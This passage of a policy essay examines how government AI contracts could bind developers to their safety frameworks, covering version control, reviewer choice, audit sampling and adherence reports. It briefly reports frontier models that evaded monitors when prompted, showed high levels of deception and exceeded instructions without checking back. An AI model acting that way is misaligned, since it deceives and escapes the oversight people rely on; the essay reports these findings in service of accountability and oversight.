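A presidential order that used contracts to regulate all of a developer's models would face the same objection, and challengers would probably add that Congress is still considering a bill on the subject. A term about the model an agency is buying looks much more like an ordinary product specification. The invented contract is legally safer still because one agency wrote it for its own purchase, whereas the mandate applied to contractors across the government. But federal law lets an agency restrict competition only as far as its needs require, and a losing bidder could protest.

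The best scope is probably different for each duty. The agency should record in the contract file how each one helps the purchase:

| Duty | Models covered | Benefit to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, tests and mitigations | The delivered model and any successor the agency will receive | It is less likely to pay for a model that the company later has to withdraw |
| Weight security | The same models | A thief with the weights could search offline for ways to attack the agency's system |
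| Internal use | In-house models that help to build, test or monitor the delivered model | A misbehaving in-house model could tamper with the product |
| Decision-maker and control of changes | Whatever the attached framework covers | The same people and rules govern the delivered model |
| Incident reports | All the developer's frontier models | An incident may reveal a fault that the delivered model shares |

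This leaves a gap, because a dangerous model that the company neither delivers nor uses on the product would appear only in an incident report. If the gap is unacceptable, Congress is the right body to close it.

### Which version binds

The contract could bind the company to the framework as it stood at award or to whatever version is current. The version at award is certain but can become outdated, while the current version keeps up with the science but lets the company rewrite its own duties. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.2 within about two months in early 2026, so a promise to follow "the current framework" could have changed meaning several times during a one-year licence.

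A clause works better if it fixes the framework version but also adopts stricter later commitments: "For the delivered model, the Contractor shall follow framework version 4.1 until this contract ends. A stricter commitment in a later version binds the Contractor from publication. A weaker one has no effect under this contract unless the Contracting Officer agrees in writing."

The contract then has to define "weaker". A change would count as weakening the framework if it removes a commitment, raises a threshold, lengthens a deadline, turns "will" into "may", or deletes a number or a named decision-maker. The reviewer can check for these changes by comparing the two texts. Google DeepMind's switch to "historical rates" would count because it deleted a number, even if the company meant the same thing.

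Suppose the hypothetical supplier drops its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, as xAI did in 2025. For the new text to apply from August 1, it must notify the agency by July 2. Under SB 53 alone, it could publish the change and its reasons up to 30 days after making it. If the officer refuses the change, the company can still publish its new framework, but the contract still requires outside testing of the delivered model until April 2028.

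If the company stops the testing anyway, the agency sends a written notice and allows 15 days for a fix. After that, the agency can withhold payment for the next adherence report, suspend use, or terminate for cause. If it terminates, the company could also have to pay some of the agency's costs of removing the system. According to Will, the final GSA clause caps that liability at 25% of the affected order, which would be $10 million if the whole purchase were one order.

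The officer should accept some weaker terms. Anthropic said it dropped a commitment to pause because the commitment discouraged honest findings about thresholds. If a company gave the same reason, the officer could accept the change in return for a promise to report every threshold result and to state what the company will do if its safeguards aren't ready.

Locking in stricter commitments could also make companies reluctant to try them. The contract could let a company label a new commitment as a trial for up to six months, during which the company could drop it just by giving notice.

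GSA's March 2026 draft has good wording for the notice. A contractor that weakened a model's guardrails had to describe the change, its purpose, how it had evaluated the change, and any new limitations or trade-offs. The same points would also suit a notice of a change to the framework. In an emergency, a company should be free to tighten a safeguard immediately and explain within a day.

### When safeguards conflict with lawful use

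A safety framework may require a company to block certain requests or withdraw a model, while the government may want to use the model for any lawful purpose. If the contract requires the company to follow the framework and also grants unlimited lawful use, the company can't always meet both terms.

GSA's March draft gave the government a licence to use AI systems for any lawful purpose and barred refusals based on a vendor's own policies. The bar did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. The law firm Jones Walker points out that most commercial systems have some safeguards built in so deeply that a contract can't override them. The draft would therefore have left trained-in refusals in place and mainly affected separate filters and account rules.

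Pullin and colleagues report that the June draft dropped both terms. Its licence covered only the purposes and scope of work defined in the contract or order, and only commercially available features. Published accounts of the final October clause do not mention either term returning. Because the final clause overrides conflicting contractor policies, a contractor that relies on a safeguard in its own policy should get that safeguard written into the contract.

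The Pentagon still wants broader rights. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic refused to remove its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and in March the Pentagon moved to exclude the company's Claude models from military systems as a supply-chain risk. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) gives both sides' arguments.

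The government's best argument is about reliability. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an under secretary also pointed out that Anthropic could change the model's weights or its safeguards, and that one of the company's executives had raised questions about a contractor using Claude in a military operation. There is also a democratic argument that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces act.

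Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It told the court that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". The dissenting judge wrote that Congress had not aimed the supply-chain law at contractors that honestly enforce restrictions the government dislikes. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

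The law is unsettled. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a narrower law. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full appeals court would probably rehear the Washington case.

The disputed bans were usage rules, not promises about capability thresholds. But the majority read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product in a way that denies its function. As Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The law might therefore also cover a company that cut off a model because its framework required it. A prior written agreement should make it harder to justify applying the law this way, though an agency's contract can't bind the Pentagon.

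The invented contract addresses the conflict in this clause: "The safeguards in Attachment C are part of the licensed product. The Contractor may restrict the model under those safeguards after 48 hours' notice, or immediately if delay would risk death or serious injury. The Contractor shall not otherwise restrict lawful Government use. During a restriction, the Contractor shall keep the last accepted version available unless that version is unsafe."

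The closed list stops the company from presenting a new usage rule as a safety measure halfway through the year. The company has a clear right to act when its framework requires it, and the agency gets notice and usually still has a working model. An agency that can't tolerate even a short interruption needs a second supplier.

### Custom government models

Some agencies have good reasons to want a model that refuses less. Suppose a biodefence team in the invented agency asks for a version that answers detailed questions about pathogens. The standard filters would make the model useless to the team, but removing them without adding other safeguards would leave a dangerous model with less protection than the public version.

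The contract should replace those filters with other safeguards. The company could test the custom version before delivery, limit access to named staff, log every session, and protect its weights more strongly than the standard model's. A named agency official would accept the remaining risk in writing. The company would then still comply with its framework, provided the framework allows government versions on these terms. The company should also remain free to decline the custom work, because a duty to build whatever the agency asks for would make the framework meaningless.

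Ownership and confidentiality terms can make the framework duty harder to check. Under GSA's March draft, the government would have owned custom versions, and the contractor would have had to treat them as confidential and delete them at the end of the contract. An agency that uses similar terms should exempt test results and access logs from deletion and let the company share them with the technical reviewer, because the custom versions are the riskiest models in the contract and would otherwise leave the least evidence.

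### Confidential annexes

The annex holds details that shouldn't be public, such as the exact questions in a weapons test, the known weaknesses of a filter or the layout of a security system. The public framework must still state each commitment and describe the kind of information in the annex, so readers can tell that a threshold exists even if they can't see the test questions behind it.

The drafter should avoid a general exception for trade secrets. The June version of GSA's clause had one in its documentation duties, and the same exception here would let a company withhold the whole annex. The contract should instead require the material and restrict who handles it. In the invented contract, three named reviewers read the annex on the company's secure system, and the agency keeps only a signed record of whether each element passed. This also leaves less for a hacker to steal from the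 agency, but the company must preserve the exact version the reviewers read in case of a dispute.

Classified results need a separate annex for reviewers with the right clearance. If no cleared reviewer is available, the agency should record that element as unchecked instead of passing it.

### Terms for smaller suppliers

Many companies that sell AI to the government don't build the underlying model. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. GSA's March draft would have made the company responsible for its AI provider's compliance, even though the company had only a standard online agreement with the provider and couldn't negotiate it. PSC (2026), a trade association for federal contractors, asked GSA to reduce the later draft's burdens and phase it in.

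The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies that sell commercial products to the government, suggested sorting AI use into incidental, supporting and core. The clause would cover only core use, where AI directly produces the contract's results or makes decisions. This is sensible for most contract duties, but it doesn't track catastrophic risk very well, because a frontier model stolen from its developer is just as dangerous when the agency uses it only to summarise memos.

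The paperwork can still depend on what each supplier controls:

- A reseller names the model and its developer, and supplies the developer's signed agreement to send documents directly to the agency. It passes on any change or incident within two business days of hearing about it, but it isn't liable for the developer's false statements unless it knew they were false.
- A small company that trains its own frontier model owes all nine elements, because the harm its model could do doesn't depend on its revenue. It can write shorter documents, and the agency can pay for the outside testing.
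- A supplier whose product doesn't use a frontier model signs a one-line statement of that fact and owes nothing else.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, need different treatment because nobody can protect or withdraw weights already public. Their developer may also have no connection with the sale. The agency could require the supplier to provide test results for the exact version the supplier installed, and decide from those results whether to use the model.

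For small orders, an agency could accept a framework that another agency has approved in the past 12 months, if the model and the framework version are the same. For a $50,000 order, the agency would then need to check only the version number and approval date.

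## Who should review the framework

Under the hypothetical contract, most safety documents go to a technical reviewer, but the contract doesn't specify who that should be. The role may require more than one organisation, because judging whether a framework is good enough (the adequacy review) is a different job from checking that the company follows it (the compliance review).

A company can pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review. Suppose its framework sets the biological threshold at novices succeeding ten times as often with the model as without it. The company runs every test on time, finds that novices succeed six times as often, and releases the model. A compliance reviewer would find nothing wrong, but an adequacy reviewer would probably object that a sixfold improvement is already dangerous. A rival with a threshold of two might have a better framework but fail the compliance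 review because it skipped half its tests.

An adequacy reviewer has to know how people make weapons and break into networks, how models misbehave, and how far to trust a test result. The reviewer can do much of this work with only the framework, the confidential annex and the test reports. A compliance reviewer has to work out what records would exist if the company had kept a promise, and then look for them. This takes ordinary audit skills but much deeper access, including access to logs, internal messages and staff.

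The timing differs too. An agency needs the adequacy review before awarding the contract and again whenever the framework changes, but it can't check compliance with most promises until the company has had time to carry them out.

### The agency, CAISI or an outside firm

| | Buying agency | CAISI | Accredited outside firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows its own purchase, but rarely employs frontier AI specialists | Tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks; has little record of auditing companies | Audit firms know compliance, and evaluation firms know models |
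| Access | Whatever the contract grants | Voluntary agreements to test models; the contract would have to add company records | Whatever the contract grants |
| Independence | Takes no money from the company, but wants the product | Takes no fees for passing a company, but answers to political officials | Weak if the company picks and pays the firm |
| Capacity | Low, especially after award | Low, but one review could serve every agency | Few firms know frontier AI, though demand could bring more |
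| Cost | Staff time | Public money | Fees, which a company would probably add to its price |
| Consistency | Poor between agencies | Good | Depends on common rules |

The buying agency has to keep the final decision, because only the contracting officer can accept or reject a deliverable. But the agency is usually a poor choice to review the framework. Contracting officers have accepted faulty subcontracting reports that took no technical knowledge to check, and an office that has waited months for a model has little reason to look for problems with it. The Energy Department is a partial exception because its national laboratories employ weapons scientists.

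### What CAISI can do now

CAISI is the obvious candidate to review whether a framework is adequate, since it already tests models for dangerous capabilities. It is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on NIST draft guidance for evaluating uplift, meaning how much a model improves what people can do. A reviewer needs to understand uplift to judge a threshold based on how much a model helps novices develop weapons. NIST doesn't list loss of control among the risks CAISI focuses on, so an agency should ask whether CAISI would review that part of a framework.

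CAISI already works with the main developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-release testing and joint research, and CAISI has renegotiated its earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. But these agreements are voluntary and concern testing models. They probably wouldn't let CAISI read a company's release approvals or question its staff, so the contract would need to grant that access.

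CAISI's budget is tight. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, though the two figures may count different things. Representative Obernolte has said CAISI probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

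Four researchers scored twelve frameworks for the SaferAI study, so even $10 million would pay for reading a handful of them, but not for regular inspections inside every developer on top of CAISI's existing work.

CAISI's legal position is also weak. It appears to rest on directives from the commerce secretary and the White House's AI Action Plan, which a later administration could change. Obernolte is sponsoring a bill to write CAISI into law.

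The bigger worry is political independence. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026) complained that the department had ousted CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, four days into the job. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had received instructions to stop publishing its test findings. By November, ABC News was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research and that the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there.

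Being closer to the president hasn't obviously given CAISI influence, though some people think it could bring the agency more prominence and money. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models just days before the Commerce Department blocked them, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision.

The danger for a buying agency is that CAISI finds a serious fault and the contracting officer never hears about it. A written agreement between the agencies should require CAISI's technical lead to sign the findings and send them directly to the contracting officer within a set period, such as 30 days. It should also name another reviewer in case CAISI misses the deadline.

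### How an outside firm would check compliance

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed guide to compliance reviews, and compares six kinds of firm that could do them. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) rate highly for compliance work, risk management, reputation and handling confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research have deep knowledge of models but no experience of compliance reviews. Consulting firms, specialist AI auditors, security auditors and law firms each have some of the useful skills, but not all of them.

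Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm as one option. This makes sense, but it can create a conflict of interest that they warn about. An evaluation firm that earns money by testing a company's models shouldn't also judge whether the company arranged proper outside testing. The contract should require an evaluation firm that has not recently worked for that developer. Homewood and colleagues also have some stake in who gets the work, because METR, an evaluation organization, employs at least one of them.

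The paper sorts a reviewer's evidence into four kinds. Take the promise that the Chief Safety Officer approves each release in writing:

- **Structural** information shows how the company intends to govern itself. An organisation chart would confirm that the post exists.
- **Procedural** information shows how it carries out its policies. The reviewer could read the signed approval for a particular model.
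- **Operational** information shows what happens in practice. In interviews, staff might reveal that the company had already announced the release date when the officer got the file.
- **Technical** information comes from the models and systems. Server logs would show whether customers got access before the officer signed.

Reviewers who checked only the organisation chart would pass a company whose safety officer had never refused or even read anything. They would learn more from deeper evidence, but collecting it creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Reviewers should therefore read the most sensitive files on the company's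 premises and equipment, while the company logs what they open.

Staff may also hold back information from reviewers because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking confidentiality agreements, or have pay that depends on a release going ahead. Private interviews help, and so would a contract term that bars the company from punishing anyone for answering a reviewer's questions.

The paper describes three levels of ambition:

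| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Method | Grade the framework's promises as written | Turn key promises into a short list of controls | Turn promises into a detailed list of controls |
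| Disclosure | The fact that a review happened | Overall result to the public, summary to key stakeholders | Summary to the public, detailed results to key stakeholders |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

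A control is a specific policy, process or technical measure that a reviewer can mark as in place or missing. For instance, a promise to keep a model's safety case accurate after release might become five controls, including a quarterly review of likely threats.

The minimalist version would be almost useless to an agency, which would learn only that an accounting firm had reviewed some charts and board minutes. Homewood and colleagues had reason to make the first step easy because they wrote for companies that volunteer, but an agency can ask for more. It needs technical evidence on the security of model weights and on test results, where a false assurance would do the most harm. It could accept procedural evidence on matters such as who holds which post. It should also schedule one review before a major release, when good conduct matters most to the agency, because staff tend to behave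 better when they expect a reviewer.

Anthropic and G42 promised outside reviews, but the public knows little about the findings. An agency buying from either company should ask to see the reviewer's reports, including what the review covered.

### How many controls to test

Reviewers rarely have time to test every control, so they test a random sample. Suppose a framework has 60 controls, the company isn't following 6 of them, and the reviewer tests 15 at random. The reviewer will find 1.5 failures on average, but has about a 16% chance of finding none.

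To see why, take the six failures one at a time. The sample leaves out 45 of the 60 controls, so the chance that it misses the first failure is 45/60. If it does, 44 of the other 59 controls are also outside the sample, so the chance of missing the next failure is 44/59, and so on:

45/60 × 44/59 × 43/58 × 42/57 × 41/56 × 40/55 ≈ 0.163

So about one company in six with this many failures would get a clean report. Larger samples help a lot when there are several failures, but much less when there is only one:

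| Controls tested | Chance of missing all 6 failures | Chance of missing a single failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16% | 75% |
| 23 | 5% | 62% |
| 30 | 1% | 50% |
| 60 | 0% | 0% |

Testing 23 controls is enough to bring the first risk just below 5%. But the reviewer would have to test 57 of the 60 controls to have a 95% chance of catching a single failure. Some single failures are very serious, such as an unprotected copy of the model weights.

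The reviewer should therefore test every critical control each time and only a sample of the rest. If 12 controls are critical, the reviewer could test all of them and 15 of the other 48, for a total of 27 tests. If all six failures were among the noncritical controls, the reviewer would have about a 9% chance of missing them all.

These figures assume that a test always reveals a failure. If a reviewer notices only 80% of the failures in the sample, the chance of a clean report from 15 tests rises from 16% to about 25%. The figures also assume that the company can't predict the sample, so the reviewer should draw it after the period under review has ended. A reviewer who finds one failure should widen the sample, because there are probably others.

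### Licensing reviewers under the new bills and laws

Congress and the states are working out who may do these reviews. *The Great American AI Act*, a federal discussion draft released by Rep. Trahan's office in June 2026, gave both jobs to a single government-licensed "independent verification organization" (IVO). Large developers would have had to hire one within a year of enactment and every six months after that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

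The FRONTIER Act, the bill that followed in July, separates the jobs. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives:

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large frontier developers | Very large ones, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Who does it | A competent third party, with no licence | A licensed IVO |
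| How often | Yearly | At least every six months, and whenever the Commerce Department requires it |
| Question | Has the developer substantially complied with its framework? | Do the framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation"? |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |

A drafter could copy much of this. The compliance auditor must get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, though the developer may require the auditor to read documents on site. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor's report must explain each material departure from the framework, and the lead auditor must sign it. Sending the adequacy report to the government and the developer at the same time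 is also a good idea, because it keeps the developer from negotiating softer findings first.

The adequacy standard is harder to use. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A reviewer would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of thousands of deaths, and there is no accepted method for doing that. The standard could also permit more danger from a very useful model. An agency would do better to ask narrower questions, such as whether each threshold leaves enough margin for error in the tests.

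To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It could lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give it a strong reason to report doubts. The bill would also shield IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury that they caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms might take the work without some protection, but the shield removes one reason to be careful.

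Agencies cannot count on having these licensed reviewers soon. If Congress passed the July text, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules. Developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire an IVO, which could take up to six months to report. The first report might arrive two years after enactment.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits but doesn't set up a system to license or oversee the auditors, according to a Future of Privacy Forum analysis from when the bill was awaiting signature. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of the idea. An agency could accept an Illinois audit report as evidence of compliance after checking who conducted the audit and what they saw.

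### Who chooses and pays

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still choose its own reviewer, even a licensed one. The best evidence that this choice matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting plants had to hire certified private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant picked and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and three co-authors, describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants.

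The researchers left about half the plants in the old system and changed several things at once for the others. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution. The true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. In response, the plants cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations.

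The old auditors already had certificates, so the experiment is a warning against relying on licensing alone. But the researchers tested the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which ones produced the result. Copying the random assignment without the repeat measurements might not have the same effect.

The remedy is harder to apply to AI reviews than to smokestack readings. An engineer can check a smokestack reading by measuring again in an afternoon, but two honest reviewers might disagree about whether a company's red team was good enough. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors, whereas only a few firms could review a frontier developer, and some already work for one. A Big Four firm does have more reputation to lose than a small pollution auditor, but it may also have other business with the developer to protect.

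The basic incentive is the same, though, and probably stronger with so few customers, because a reviewer who angers one of five large developers could lose a fifth of the market. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly complains that AI safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on outside assessors that the companies select. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

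On December 6, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. Each company hires its own auditors, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. An agency should ask for the resulting reports but shouldn't accept that a company has hired an auditor as evidence of compliance.

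FedRAMP, the cloud security programme, has long combined private and government review. Cloud companies have typically chosen and paid an assessor from a list of recognised firms, and the government has then decided whether to authorise the service. The government's review gives agencies a second check on the assessor's work before they buy, but it only helps if someone acts on the reviewers' doubts. That check failed when FedRAMP authorised the Microsoft product whose security its own reviewers couldn't vouch for.

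Another option is federally funded research and development centers, which do technical work for the government under long-term agreements. In the October proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, Liu suggests using them as outside assessors for the classified cyber process under Executive Order 14409. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a MITRE center. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from AI developers, and they already have secure facilities and technical staff.

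They could also review safety frameworks, particularly annexes with classified test results. They are independent of industry but still depend on the agencies that sponsor them. Liu's case for them is based on their AI and cybersecurity work, so an agency would need to check that the center it used also had biologists.

### Dividing the work in one purchase

The hypothetical contract leaves about six weeks between offers and award to review whether the framework is adequate. CAISI would be the first choice to do the review, and a federally funded center would be the fallback. Other agencies buying from the same developer could then rely on that review until the framework changes.

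An agency has to judge offers by the criteria in its solicitation, so the reviewer can't reject a framework just because it dislikes it. The solicitation should therefore include the adequacy questions, such as "Does the Offeror explain, with evidence, why a model just below each threshold would not add materially to catastrophic risk?" A company with a threshold of ten would struggle to answer that, and the agency could reject its offer on a stated ground. Experts will sometimes disagree about the answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. The reviewer should give its reasons in writing and let the company reply before the contracting officer decides.

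To review compliance, the agency should hire an outside firm itself. The company can object to a particular firm on security grounds but can't choose one. The agency should also pay the firm from its own budget rather than collect a fee from the company and pass it on, because federal law generally requires agencies to send money they receive to the Treasury unless Congress has said otherwise.

The firm would examine weight security and the test results in March and April 2027, before staff get access, and sample the other controls after the first adherence report in November. Someone from another organisation could repeat a fifth of the tests, or about five of the 27, without telling the firm in advance which ones. This is the easiest part of the Gujarat design to copy.

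## Adherence reports and executive attestation

An outside firm that samples a company's controls needs the adherence report as its starting point. If the company writes only that it "remained in compliance throughout the period", the firm has to reconstruct months of events before it can test anything.

### What the report should contain

The company should give every commitment its own entry, including the ones it kept. Each entry needs:

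- the commitment, copied word for word from the framework version attached to the contract;
- whether the company met it in full, in part or not at all;
- the record that proves this, with its date and where the reviewer can read it;
- any exception, with its start and end dates and how the company discovered it;
- who approved the exception, and whether they did so before or after it began;
- corrective steps, each with a responsible post and a date.

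Companies often leave out dates for planned work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, explained that the company had paused some high-risk training environments and restarted most of them. Others were waiting for an updated monitoring tool that Anthropic planned to deploy "soon", so an agency can't tell when the deployment is overdue.

Here is how the supplier in the invented contract might report a missed evaluation deadline:

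| Field | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | "We run every threshold test before release, and during development after six months or a fourfold increase in training compute, whichever comes first." |
| Status | Missed. The biological test of the successor model was due on September 1, 2027. We finished it on September 12, 11 days late. |
| Cause | Our recruitment firm found only 31 of the 60 novices we needed. We had booked it five weeks ahead, which left no time to replace it. |
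| Approval | On August 30, the Chief Safety Officer approved a delay of up to 14 days, on condition that no more employees got access to the model. |
| Effect | The 95% range for the success ratio was 1.1 to 1.6, below the threshold of 2. Training compute had grown 1.4-fold since the last test. |
| Evidence | Test log, signed exception, and access log for September 1–12. |
| Corrective steps | Signed a second recruitment firm on October 8 (done). Book novices 12 weeks ahead from December 1, 2027 (Head of Evaluations). |
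| Next test due | March 1, 2028. The late finish does not move this date. |

The good result doesn't cancel the breach, because on September 1 the company didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold. The approval date also matters, because if the officer had signed on September 20, the reviewer would have learned that the company noticed the deadline only after missing it.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished some evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that others lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It said the extra days had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. The longer interval may have been sensible, since rushed tests can understate what a model can do. But under the invented contract, Anthropic would need the contracting officer's consent to extend the deadline, and it couldn't list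 the extension as a corrective step.

### When reports fall due

The invented contract requires adherence reports in November and April. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) similarly commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must also produce a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an in-house model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public.

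A contract should also require a short report before the agency receives a successor model. The report would cover only the commitments due before release, which staff are most tempted to skip when a launch date is close. After an incident, the company describes what happened in its 72-hour notice. Within another 30 days, it should explain which commitments were meant to prevent the incident and why they didn't. The company also shouldn't wait for the next scheduled report to disclose a missed critical commitment, and the contract could give it ten business days to do so.

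Every report also needs a rule for problems discovered after the period it covers. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered events up to July 15 and came out on August 14, the 30-day gap that its policy allows. Between those dates, Anthropic discovered that it had again trained models on transcripts it had meant to filter out. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company disclosed this in its report even though the discovery came after the cutoff. A contract should require companies to disclose any exception they know about on the day they sign the report.

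### What companies report now

Anthropic's August Risk Report is unusually frank. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

A good example of an adherence entry concerns filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging. Anthropic later scanned the conversations and had staff read the 62 high-risk ones that did not come from its own teams or planned red-teaming. They found no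 clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic then raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" because the earlier report had overlooked these platforms.

OpenAI published its safety documents for GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It also reports that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. The longer system card has a dated change log, in which OpenAI recorded on September 22 that it had updated some of its alignment tests. An adherence report could include the same kind of log.

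Neither company goes through its framework line by line, so a reader has to match commitments to evidence:

| Commitment | Can an outsider trace it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish every three to six months, covering events up to at most 30 days earlier | Yes, from the dates |
| Anthropic: report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described earlier | Partly, because only the disclosed ones are visible |
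| Anthropic: analyse a much riskier in-house model within 30 days | Hardly, because the clock starts with an internal judgement |
| Anthropic: get an outside review if a report on a highly capable model has significant redactions | Hardly, because the company's leaders, board or trust decide what counts as significant |
| Anthropic: update the board every quarter on possible noncompliance | No, because the policy doesn't promise to publish the updates |
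| OpenAI: decide whether the model crosses a capability threshold | Yes |
| OpenAI: apply safeguards to match | Partly, because the overview names isolation, encryption and monitoring but gives no pass mark for them |
| OpenAI: have its leaders decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable | No, because the overview doesn't name who decided or record any objections |

Even a traceable answer can mislead if the commitment has changed. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. An adherence report should give each result against the threshold in force at the start of the period and against any new one.

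Redactions also limit adherence reports. Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model check the draft Risk Report against internal messages, documents and code. According to the model's review, Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment when it could have published an abstracted version. The agency's technical reviewer should get the full account in the confidential annex.

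### What outsiders learned about a withheld model

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

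This told outsiders what kind of behaviour worried OpenAI, but apparently not which tests the model failed, its scores, the pass mark, or whether the company's framework required it to hold the model back. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, could describe the decision only as "seemingly unilateral". It also wasn't clear to everyone whether the decision was final, since Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reported a delay. The Wall Street Journal reported the news before OpenAI confirmed it.

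OpenAI explained an earlier delay better. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the delay to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. According to *Path to Astra*, the company paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back larger runs for longer and restarted one on August 28. This account gives a cause, a remedy and a date, but an agency would also want to know what requirements the company had to meet before restarting.

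An adherence entry for a withheld model should state the failed test, the score, the pass mark, who decided to withhold the model and when. It should also state whether employees still use the model. Anthropic, for example, doesn't plan to release its Model 2 but uses it in-house. An agency told only that a company has withheld a model might wrongly assume that the model is no longer running.

### The secure-software form

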